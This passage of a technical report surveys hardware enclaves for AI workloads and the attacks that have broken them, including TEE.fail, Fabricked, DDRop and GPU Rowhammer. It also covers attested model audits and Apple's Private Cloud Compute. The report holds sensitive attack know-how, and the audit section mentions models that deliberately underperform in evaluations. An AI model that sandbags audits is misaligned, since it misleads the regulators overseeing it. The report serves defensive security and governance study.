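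The security chip loads the keys into encryption circuits between the tiles and the host. The tiles fetch the program and then the scans in blocks of up to 1 KB, and the circuits decrypt each block and check it for tampering. Each block also carries a number that shows where it belongs. If a tile requests block 7 and the host sends block 3, the block passes the tampering check because it is genuine, but the tile detects the wrong number and raises a security alarm. The numbers and authentication codes take up 32 bytes of a full 1,024-byte block, or about 3%.

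When training ends, the IPU encrypts the trained model with a key that only the agreed recipients can get. The chip can leave trusted mode only through a reset, which wipes its memory and keys.

### Leaving the CPU out

The hospitals have to trust the IPU, the security chip, the compiler and the machine-learning framework, but not the server's CPU, operating system or driver. ITX therefore works even with a CPU that has no enclave. The hospitals also don't have to trust the developer's description of the program, because they can read its source code, compile it themselves and check that the result matches.

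The security chip generates its own root secret the first time it starts and never reveals it, even to the manufacturer. Intel, by contrast, keeps a copy of one of the root keys in its processors. Vaswani and colleagues also assume that attackers may control the factories that make and assemble the hardware. Graphcore would therefore put a secret into each batch of security chips and test the finished boards to check that nobody had swapped in a chip with malicious firmware.

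Excluding the CPU works best for training, where the data owners can prepare everything in advance, but it also works for a model with a few regular users, each with their own key. It would be slow for a public chatbot, because many users come and go and the IPU's keys would have to change constantly. Vaswani and colleagues suggest adding a small server, inside a CPU enclave, that receives requests and re-encrypts them in batches for the IPU. Users would then have to trust a CPU, but the enclave would contain much less software than a confidential virtual machine.

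### What the tests measured

Vaswani and colleagues trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared ITX with an unprotected IPU and with 48 cores of an AMD server processor running a SEV-SNP virtual machine.

| Model | Unprotected IPU (images a second) | IPU with ITX (images a second) | Extra time with ITX | Speed of ITX (SEV-SNP processor = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% | 13.6 |
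| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% | 17.3 |
| ResNet-110 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% | 13.4 |

The abstract reports an overhead of under 5% and up to 17 times the speed of a CPU enclave, but these figures come from different models. Only ResNet-110 had an overhead below 5%, and it ran about 13 times as fast as on the CPU. ResNet-56 ran 17 times as fast as on the CPU, with an overhead of 14%.

Most of the overhead comes from starting and ending the enclave. ITX added 34 seconds to ResNet-110's training, which took 1,089 seconds without protection. Based on the speeds in the table, it also added about 34 seconds to ResNet-20's training, which took 58 seconds without protection. Encrypting data during training accounted for 4% of the total overhead. A fixed delay of 34 seconds would add about 0.04% to a job that lasts a day.

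The speed advantage over the CPU comes mostly from the IPU itself, which was 12 to 20 times as fast as the AMD processor even without protection. It could probably have been faster, because the test chips ran at 900 MHz out of a possible 1,400, according to Vaswani and colleagues' conference slides. They did not compare ITX with a protected GPU, the more likely alternative for most developers.

The tests also used very little of the encryption circuits' capacity, which is 32 GB a second. Processing 27,430 CIFAR-10 images a second needs only about 1% of that, even at four bytes per colour value. If the circuits reach their full speed in practice, they would be about three times as fast as the protected connection that Asad and Grunseid measured on NVIDIA's B200. On the B200, the CPU has to encrypt data for the GPU during the job, whereas ITX's users encrypt their data beforehand and can reuse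 it for several models.

### Large models and unfinished parts

ResNet-110 has fewer than two million weights, so it fits easily into an IPU's memory. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 would need at least 156 IPUs. The prototype used only one IPU and has no circuits to encrypt data passing between IPUs, so an attacker with physical access could read or alter that data. A single IPU could instead fetch the weights from the host as needed, but at 32 GB a second, each pass through the model would take more than four seconds.

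The security chip is another weak point because it is a standard microcontroller separate from the IPU, and an attacker who tapped the wiring between them could read the keys. Vaswani and colleagues say that a later IPU could solve both problems by encrypting its links and putting the root of trust on the IPU itself.

The prototype did not implement the full design. It did not check the program's fingerprint after decrypting the program, which might let the host substitute another one. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the prototype could not yet securely resume an interrupted job. Even the full design doesn't guarantee that a job resumes from its latest saved state, so it doesn't fully provide freshness. The researchers tested that the security circuits worked as specified, but left attempts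 to break them for future work. In 2023, they still described ITX as experimental and said it needed significant work before production.

### Private AI Compute: TPUs behind CPU enclaves

Google uses its TPUs for its own AI services and rents them to cloud customers. In November 2025, it introduced Private AI Compute, which sends requests from phones to larger models in its data centres. The requests can include private messages, emails and photos.

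In Google's Private AI Compute, the phone sends an encrypted request to a server inside a CPU enclave. A second enclave chooses a group of TPUs to run the model, and a third checks the answer against Google's policies before the phone receives it. In a diagram in its technical brief, Google labels the CPU servers a "secure enclave" based on AMD's SEV-SNP and the TPU servers a "hardened TPU platform", which it links to Titan, its own security chip. The system is therefore weak evidence that the TPU itself has an enclave.

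Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. The review, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), describes how a phone decides whether to trust a server. In ordinary remote attestation, the user's device checks the signed report. Here, the phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software, and Google's key store holds the matching private key. The key store uses that key only for a server approved by Borg Prime, which manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime approves a server after checking its attestation, so the phone relies on one part of Google to check another.

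Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that outsiders could still get users' data if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. For example, Borg Prime could approve a modified server that sends copies of users' requests elsewhere. They consider this unavoidable, because whoever designs the chips could always build in a way to extract data.

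That reasoning explains why users have to trust the chip's maker, but not why the same company also has to check the attestation. If phones checked AMD's signed reports themselves, Google would find it harder to replace the software on the CPU servers unnoticed. Google has taken a step in this direction by publishing fingerprints of its server software, and it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

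The review took 100 person-days and found several problems. For example, an attacker might be able to use timing to identify users whose internet addresses Google's relay is meant to hide. The reviewers rated this as hard to exploit, and Google argues that traffic from many users makes it harder still. The review excluded the AMD platform that the CPU enclaves depend on. It included the TPU platform in its 21-day study of the overall architecture but did not examine it in detail. The review therefore provides much better evidence about the software around the TPUs than about the TPUs themselves.

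### TPU 8tx

In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx. IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) reports that it is "the first cloud Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) system to deliver hardware-enforced confidential computing". Google aims it at governments and regulated companies that want to run AI on sensitive data.

The 8tx uses the same chip as the TPU 8t, which Google designed for training large models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, Google changed the network that connects the chips and replaced its own Axion CPUs with AMD's EPYC processors. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google had promoted Axion as a more efficient choice for the related TPU 8i. It hasn't explained the switch to AMD. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips, to secure* suggests the likely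 reason is that Google's existing confidential virtual machines all run on AMD or Intel processors.

According to AMD's brief description, the system checks a TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to the CPU's protected memory. Prompts, weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and in transit to and from the TPU. AMD promises "hardware isolation" while the TPU computes, but doesn't claim that the TPU's own memory is encrypted. The 8tx may therefore isolate that memory without encrypting it, as NVIDIA's H100 does.

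Direct access could make the 8tx faster than NVIDIA's current confidential GPUs, which rely on bounce buffers. AMD describes a design similar to the TDISP standard but doesn't name the standard.

According to TechRadar, Google claims that protection on the TPU 8tx has a "near-zero" performance penalty and that the system has up to half the latency of the TPU 8t. Comparing the two can't show how much the protection affects performance, because they also have different CPUs and networks. Measuring that would require running the same 8tx with protection on and off. Outsiders have had little chance to do this, because Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the 8tx as "Coming soon" in mid-November 2026, and Google had not announced prices or a release date.

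TechRadar reports that, according to Google's documentation, customers can't currently attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. Google does rent out confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs, so a cloud customer who needs an enclave on an accelerator can use a GPU until the 8tx becomes available.

| | ITX | Private AI Compute | TPU 8tx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host CPU the user must trust | None for training | AMD | AMD |
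| Who checks the attestation | The owners of the data and model | Google | Not announced |
| Published detail | Full design and speed tests | Technical brief and NCC Group's review | Short descriptions from Google and AMD |
| Outside security testing | None reported | NCC Group, without the AMD platform | None announced |
| Status | Experimental board from 2020 | In use on Pixel phones | Coming soon |

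### What a purpose-built chip gains

ITX shows that a chip designed for machine learning can have a better enclave than a GPU, mainly because the chip's work is predictable. An IPU can run many steps without a command from the host, so it avoids most of the launch delays that slow NVIDIA's protected GPUs.

The fixed schedule also reveals less through timing than the separate GPU programs that *Telekine* exploited. With ITX, the host can see the number and size of the batches and how long each batch takes, but not how long each layer takes. Vaswani and colleagues expect this to reveal little about typical training jobs, where every batch has the same size. Requests to a chatbot vary in length, so the compiler would have to pad them to a standard size, or the host could infer their length from the timing.

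Keeping all the data on the chip is a further advantage, because an attacker has no external memory to tap during the calculation. This is much harder for large models. Tom's Hardware lists 128 MB of on-chip memory for the TPU 8t, compared with 216 GB of high-bandwidth memory. Nearly all of a large language model's weights would have to be kept in that chip's high-bandwidth memory, as on a GPU.

The 8tx also has a larger trusted computing base than ITX. According to AMD, the CPU prepares the data and coordinates the TPUs' work, so customers have to trust AMD's processor and the software in their virtual machine. Vaswani and colleagues write that TDISP is more efficient than ITX's encryption method and requires fewer changes to programs, but works only with confidential virtual machines, which include an operating system and drivers. If the 8tx works this way, Google has given up ITX's smaller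 trusted computing base to make the system easier to use.

### Testing the 2020 cost argument

ITX partly supports the 2020 argument that security work costs too much for chips made in small numbers. The circuits themselves seem cheap, since they occupy less than 1% of the IPU's area and required no changes to its cores or memory. Graphcore could also use a standard microcontroller as the root of trust.

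The engineering around those circuits was more demanding, because the team had to write firmware, extend the compiler and design a way to certify each device. Graphcore worked with Microsoft, whose researchers made up most of the team, and they still produced only a prototype. This fits the 2020 argument that small chip makers would struggle to afford an enclave on their own.

The TPU 8tx shows how a large company can avoid much of the cost. Google did not design a separate chip for confidential computing, and AMD had already developed the CPU enclave for its server processors. Google Cloud uses the same generation of AMD processors in its confidential machines with NVIDIA GPUs, so it can probably reuse some of the software and security reviews from those machines. Google says its modular approach lets it deliver specialised systems in months instead of years.

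Changing the host is not enough, however, because the TPU itself has to prove its identity, decrypt the data it receives and keep other software out of its memory. The 8t chip, or another part on its board, must therefore already have circuits for this. Google has not said what they cost, but it can spread the expense over every 8t it makes, including those in systems without confidential computing. The 2020 argument holds for a chip maker that has to develop an enclave for one small product, but is much weaker for a company that can share the work across a family of chips.

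Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei also design their own accelerators and run large clouds, so they could spread the cost in the same way. The 8tx announcement doesn't establish whether any of them did so before Google. AMD and Google claim only the first confidential cloud TPU, and TPUs are Google's own chips.

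## Attacks that broke the enclaves underneath

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and Google's TPU 8tx all depend on a CPU enclave from Intel or AMD, and researchers have broken those enclaves several times. Some attacks need only control of the server's software, while others need a few minutes of physical access to the hardware. The most damaging attacks let an attacker forge attestation reports. A customer who believes a forged report will send secrets to a machine that doesn't protect them.

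### Foreshadow

Processors run some instructions speculatively and discard the results if the guess was wrong, but traces can remain in the chip's caches. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack used such traces to recover keys from SGX enclaves, including keys that Intel used for attestation, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents.

Foreshadow needed control of the machine's software but no special equipment. In response, Intel updated its processors' microcode, the replaceable low-level instructions inside a chip, and later changed the chips themselves. Several of the newer attacks can't be fixed this way.

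### TEE.fail: reading the memory bus

When Intel moved SGX to large servers in 2021, its engineers wrote that an attacker with physical access could defeat the new memory encryption by watching encrypted data change over time. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that does this with an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory.

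Server enclaves encrypt deterministically, so the same value at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an attacker who has learned what the encrypted "yes" looks like can recognise it every time it reappears there, without the encryption key.

Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports building it for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a dishonest operator already has.

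Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could use that key to sign reports for software running outside an enclave, on any processor. A hospital that checked such a report would find a valid signature and the expected measurement, and would release the decryption key for its scans.

The same method can take secrets from a customer's own enclave, so replacing the attestation keys wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers extracted the master key of Secret, a blockchain network that relies on SGX to keep its contracts private. They also took signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on one of AMD's newest server processors. Those processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from someone watching the memory bus.

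The attack also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. A customer relies on the CPU's report to show that the software using the GPU is inside a confidential virtual machine. After forging that report, Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, which is known as relayed attestation. They then ran two applications without any enclave protection, including a chat interface for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's checks. Customers could no longer tell whether their work was running in the GPU's enclave, even though the enclave was intact and the attack did not require reading a protected GPU's memory or stealing a key from one.

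Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel repeats in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in current processors through a microcode update. Some blockchain services now accept only processors confirmed to be in a secure data centre.

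### Fabricked: an attack through software alone

A large server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an internal network, which carries data between the cores, the memory and attached devices. AMD calls its network Infinity Fabric. The motherboard's start-up firmware configures part of it, even though SEV-SNP is supposed to work with firmware that the customer doesn't trust.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious firmware could misdirect data that AMD's security processor was writing to memory. Some of those writes set up the table that records which virtual machine owns each page. Without them, the table no longer stopped the hypervisor from reaching the customer's memory.

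The Fabricked attack requires control of the hypervisor and the firmware, which a cloud operator has, but no physical access or equipment. The attacker can read and change everything in the victim's memory, forge attestation reports and switch a running virtual machine into debug mode. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it and has since patched it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates the public disclosure to April 2026.

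AMD ties its attestation keys to firmware versions, so a customer can require the patch and refuse any processor that still runs vulnerable firmware. A customer who accepts old versions could still receive a forged attestation report.

Fabricked worked against AMD, but that doesn't show Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine both, but gave up on Intel because its equivalent checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes much more about how its processors start up, which makes flaws easier to find.

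Two more attacks exploit other flaws in SEV-SNP, and both use only software. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) also used Infinity Fabric, this time to make the security processor write values chosen by the attacker. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) attacked the circuitry in AMD's processors that keeps track of a program's stack, its working memory for function calls. Researchers have now found several such flaws, so patching one doesn't justify much confidence that the next will take long to find.

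### DDRop: making the processor read old data

TEE.fail reads encrypted memory. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack whose interposer can instead drop writes to memory. The processor doesn't detect the missing write, so it later reads old data that still decrypts correctly.

The same Leuven group had already attacked servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, using a device called Battering RAM that KU Leuven priced at less than 50 euros. DDRop works on DDR5, the current type. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) list $159 of parts per device in *DDRop*, priced for a batch of ten and excluding labour and development. They have published the designs, so another attacker would not have to repeat the development.

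Someone has to visit the server once, for a few minutes, to install the device. After that, the attacker works entirely through software, with control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. DDRop's board is compact and runs at full speed, whereas TEE.fail's second-hand equipment was bulky and needed a slower memory bus, which an observant administrator might notice.

De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated two attacks on Intel TDX. In the first, they turned on debug mode in a victim's virtual machine, which let the hypervisor copy out the virtual machine's memory in readable form. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They then restored the original settings, so the victim's attestation still looked normal. In the second, they started their own virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed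 a valid report containing the false measurement.

Intel's recent server processors offer a stronger memory mode called cryptographic integrity, which Intel recommends as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode would stop the debug attack, because that attack tampers with the memory of someone else's virtual machine, but it would not stop the forged report, which only requires attackers to alter their own virtual machine.

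The researchers report that DDRop also affects AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX, though they describe forged attestation only for TDX. They told Intel and AMD before publishing. Both companies generally treat physical attacks as out of scope, which would include DDRop. A complete fix would need new hardware, because current processors can't check whether the data they read is the latest.

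| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What the attacker gained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Software | None | SGX keys, including attestation keys | Microcode, then new chips |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Software and memory bus | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, secrets from SGX and SEV-SNP | None for current chips |
| Fabricked, 2026 | Hypervisor and firmware | None | SEV-SNP memory, forged reports | Patched |
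| DDRop, 2026 | Software and one short visit | $159 in parts | TDX memory, forged reports | Partial, for one of two attacks |

### Why server enclaves gave up freshness

The original SGX would have resisted both physical attacks. Its counters changed the encryption with every write, so an attacker could not have built a dictionary of encrypted values, and the processor would have detected a missing write.

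This protection becomes harder to provide as memory grows. If each entry in a tree of counters covers eight entries below it, and the bottom row covers 64-byte blocks, then 128 MB of memory (about two million blocks) needs seven levels and 1 TB (about 17 billion blocks) needs twelve. In the worst case, the processor has to check every level before it can trust a single block.

Intel gave up the old guarantees to make the encrypted memory larger. Chuang and colleagues describe an increase from 512 MB to 1 TB, though early SGX processors set aside only 128 MB. Even 512 MB would hold less than 0.4% of the largest Llama 2 model, so running that model at a useful speed requires an enclave without the old guarantees.

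A processor may not need to guarantee freshness for all of its memory. A model's weights stay the same while it answers requests, so an attacker who restores an old copy of them changes nothing. DDRop's attacks on TDX targeted small structures that control the virtual machine, such as the tables that translate its memory addresses. Guaranteeing freshness only for those structures might block the attacks while slowing the processor only modestly. The customer's changing data would still be open to replay, and deterministic encryption would still expose the rest of memory to TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues consider providing the old guarantees for large encrypted memories an open research problem.

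### Bit flips in GPU memory

A separate series of attacks uses Rowhammer against the memory on graphics cards. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A user who is allowed to run ordinary programs on a GPU can alter someone else's data this way, without special equipment.

The first such attack, GPUHammer, appeared in 2025 and could do little more than damage a model's accuracy. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, the records that decide which memory each program can reach, and could then read and change anything in the GPU's memory. It stole cryptographic keys and a language model's weights, and cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as high as 80% to 0% by altering one instruction in an NVIDIA library. It also took full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU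 switched on. The IOMMU is a hardware unit meant to limit which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach.

GPUBreach ran on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, while error correction was switched off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA already recommended switching it on. After hearing about GPUBreach in November 2025, the company replied that it might update its security notice.

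That advice is no longer enough, because Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused so many bit flips that some fell close together, where error correction can't repair them. They compared their results with published figures for the earlier attacks, all on GDDR6 memory with error correction off.

| Attack | Card | Bit flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
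| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | 73,000–378,000 |

The team could test error correction only on the A6000, because their cloud provider didn't let them switch it on for the other three cards. On the A6000, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it wrongly treated as repaired. Each detected error disables the card until someone resets it, so an attacker could crash it about once an hour. With error correction on, Lin and colleagues also took control of the host after about four days of preparation. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA published updated guidance in August. A lasting fix would probably require stronger error correction or better defences in the memory chips.

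The GPUThor paper reports that GDDRHammer can give an attacker full control of the host if the IOMMU is off. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* also reports full control, without stating that condition, while heise online's *GPUBreach* states that GDDRHammer can't achieve it.

None of these attacks has been shown to break a confidential H100 or B200. Both GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the GPUThor tests included neither. Lin and colleagues tested one card with HBM, an A30, and found no bit flips. They also found none on an A10, an L4, an L40 or an RTX 4090. This is only weak evidence that HBM is safe, because they designed their method for one generation of GDDR6 cards. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's notice suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be susceptible to Rowhammer.

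Confidential mode also changes who could carry out the attack, because Rowhammer needs a program running on the GPU and the customer's virtual machine decides what runs there. A hostile host would first have to get its own program running there, or find a customer who shares the GPU with someone else.

### Timing leaks around confidential GPUs

Researchers have published little evidence of side channels on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The closest result is from Gu and colleagues, who recorded 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the H100's management processor and found a link between a transfer's duration and its size. They did not use this possible leak to recover a customer's data, but they recommend making these transfers all take the same time or adding random delays.

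*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying attack on GPUs in ordinary use, in servers where two customers each have their own GPU. Both GPUs reach the computer's main memory through the same controller, so one customer can tell when the other's GPU is busy by timing its own reads. Estimates of the length of a language model's answers, made from these timings, had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the actual lengths. For models that refuse requests briefly, the timings also revealed whether the model had refused, with up to 95.5% accuracy (averaged over refusals and answers).

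The attack failed on about a third of new runs, and it works only when the victim's model keeps sending data to main memory. A typical production set-up, which sends its data in bursts, leaked too little to be useful. Giving the two customers separate memory controllers almost removed the signal.

The tests used workstation and server cards, and they don't show a leak in confidential mode. But encryption alone wouldn't prevent one, because the attacker measures when data moves and doesn't need to read it. NVIDIA's current confidential GPUs also exchange data with the CPU through ordinary memory, so confidential mode is worth testing directly. *When Agents Handle Secrets* notes that researchers have not systematically studied how language models' memory use might leak from enclaves.

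### Whether enclaves should withstand physical access

Intel and AMD have good reasons for leaving physical attacks out of their threat models. A software attack can spread remotely to thousands of servers, while an attacker using an interposer has to get into a secured data centre and install it in one machine at a time. Without physical protection, an enclave still guards against other customers, hackers who take over the hypervisor and administrators who never enter the building, which are the more likely threats for most companies that rent from a large cloud. Both manufacturers also documented this limit years before TEE.fail, and protecting against physical attacks would mean going back to much smaller or slower enclaves.

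Intel also advises customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Each processor presents its own certificate during attestation, and the machines' owner can state which certificates belong to its processors. A customer can then accept only processors in a building it trusts.

This does not help a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator owns the building and employs the guards. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an enclave as something that can "keep the cloud provider from seeing what is being computed". That provider already controls the hypervisor and the firmware, so to carry out DDRop it needs only $159 of parts and brief physical access to the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who could get that access, including a dishonest technician, someone who tampers with the server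 during delivery, and a government that orders the operator to cooperate.

Sellers of confidential computing don't always make clear that its protection against physical access is limited. Asad and Grunseid, whose company works in this field, list "someone with physical access" among the people who can read data on an ordinary server, and write that hardware-based confidential computing closes this gap. Intel and AMD don't promise this protection for the CPU. On the GPU, it depends on how hard it is to reach the memory inside the chip's package. Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell encrypts this memory, which contradicts Verma and Drean's account.

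TEE.fail also weakens the argument that physical attacks affect only one machine at a time. An attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use that key to sign reports for any number of unprotected machines. A customer of a well-guarded data centre could therefore be deceived by a key from a server that was never in the building. Checking which processor signed the report would prevent this, but someone has to vouch for each processor's location, and usually only the operator can.

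The manufacturers' position is therefore defensible for a hospital that trusts the physical security of a large cloud company's data centers but not all of the company's software and staff. But a developer that must keep its model's weights secret from the server's owner needs protection that no current Intel or AMD server enclave offers.

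## What attestation can prove to an outside auditor

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a model with particular weights scored 51% on a test of general knowledge. The developer won't reveal the weights, the regulator won't reveal the questions, and the test runs on a cloud company's machine that neither fully trusts. If the test runs inside an enclave, an attestation can support most of the developer's claim. This signed report can contain hashes of the weights, the questions and the marking code, along with evidence that a genuine chip ran the program.

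The attestation report can't show other things a regulator usually wants to know, such as whether the marking code works properly, whether customers get the same model, or whether the developer is running an untested model on other machines.

### How an attested audit works

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of such a test in *Attestable Audits*. The developer checks the enclave's attestation, then sends the enclave the encrypted weights. The auditor does the same with the questions and marking code, which it has already agreed with the regulator.

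The enclave runs the test in a sandbox so that neither the model nor the marking code can interfere with the rest of the enclave's software. It then publishes the score and an attestation linking the score to the model and the test in a transparency log, a public record designed to expose later changes.

Customers can use the log too. An enclave that serves the model compares the hash of the model's weights with the hash in the log and shuts down if they differ. With each answer, the customer receives a signed record of the prompt, the answer, the model's hash and the audit score. A customer who gets a harmful answer could use this record to show a regulator that the answer came from the audited model.

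### The cost of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a confidential virtual machine. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered answering multiple-choice questions, summarizing news articles, and responding to harmful requests. For comparison, they ran the compressed model outside an enclave and ran a 16-bit version on a GPU.

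| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | NVIDIA L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for a CPU without an enclave. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than the unprotected CPU, but it cost about twice as much because it needed a larger rented server.

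A small audit is still practical when the outputs are short. The summaries had a median length of 38 tokens, so generating 500 of them would take about three hours and cost a little over a dollar. But a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would need about a month to answer 500 questions, compared with seven hours on the GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU enclave could reduce the overhead to about five times. That estimate looks cautious, since losses in tests on a single H100 have been under 20%. They also wrote in 2025 that GPU enclaves couldn't span several GPUs, but NVIDIA's Blackwell enclaves now cover up to eight.

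### What an attested score leaves open

The score may come from a slightly different model than the one customers use. Because the enclave had little memory, the design lets a developer audit a compressed copy and deploy the original. An attestation proves that the copy was made from the original, but not that they behave alike. In the prototype's tests, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the multiple-choice questions than the 16-bit version, although the two also had different limits on prompt length.

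A score can also vary by chance. The same compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% in the three CPU tests, a spread that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how it picks words. They also cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. An attestation would certify such a model's score as genuine, because the model did give the answers that were scored.

The hash of the marking code identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash, which is difficult unless rebuilding the program gives exactly the same file. The hash may also leave out something important. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security company Trail of Bits, which emphasised this problem.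 If a setting outside the measured files can switch off a safety filter, for example, the operator can change how the system behaves without changing the hash.

The auditor also has to trust the chip maker. In the prototype this is Amazon, which also runs the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that anyone faking the result would have to break all of them. But each extra enclave receives the weights and the questions, so a break in any one could expose both.

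### Private Cloud Compute

Most users can't inspect a service's software, but a company can publish it for experts to check. Apple does this with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which since 2024 has handled AI requests that are too demanding for a user's Apple device. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple lists every production version in a transparency log, and users' devices connect only to servers whose measurements match the log. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports that Apple has also released the source code of some important security components and lets researchers run the software in a virtual test environment.

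Apple could still write software that leaks data, but it would have to publish that software where researchers might notice the leak. Apple would also find it hard to send one user's requests to a secretly modified server, because the user's device checks the server's measurement. In Google's Private AI Compute, by contrast, Google's systems make this check.

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists the hardware as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. PCC therefore now relies partly on TDX, whose attestations researchers have forged.

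According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system. This should make it harder to use a key stolen from a server elsewhere. Apple also requires attestations from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak users' data, so a stolen Intel key alone shouldn't be enough. If Titan provides one of the two, this requirement protects less against Google, because Google makes Titan and runs the servers.

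Apple also includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base, and Google says the two companies have developed open-source software for the host. Enclave designers usually leave the host out, but Apple doesn't rely on the enclave alone to stop attacks from the host, so it wants outsiders to be able to inspect the host.

Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview that summer. It has promised to publish all the software in executable form and to give researchers access to live servers. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide was due later in the year and that Apple and Google had not disclosed which data-centre regions they were using. Apple still uses conventional audits. Its *SOC 3* (2026), a report involving the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covers the controls on PCC's provisioning system.

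### Connecting to the wrong machine

A valid attestation is of little use to an auditor whose data goes to a different machine. Most secure internet connections use a protocol called TLS, which begins with a handshake in which the server proves its identity with a certificate and agrees on encryption keys with the client. Attested TLS adds an enclave's attestation to this handshake.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that Intel's version and a proposed internet standard replaced the certificate with the attestation. The client could check what software the server was running but not whose server it was, so an attacker could divert the connection to any machine running the same software in an enclave. If the attacker had broken into one such enclave, every client using the protocol would be at risk.

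CVE-2026-33697 is a separate flaw that allows a relay attack, and fixing diversion doesn't prevent it. In the hospital example at the start of this report, the chip signed gᴮ, the enclave's contribution to the shared key, so the host couldn't replace it. In the vulnerable designs, the chip signs a temporary public key, and the enclave uses the matching private key to sign the handshake. An attacker who obtains that private key can request a genuine attestation from the enclave, pass it to the client, and sign a different gᴮ. The client then encrypts its data with a key that the attacker knows.

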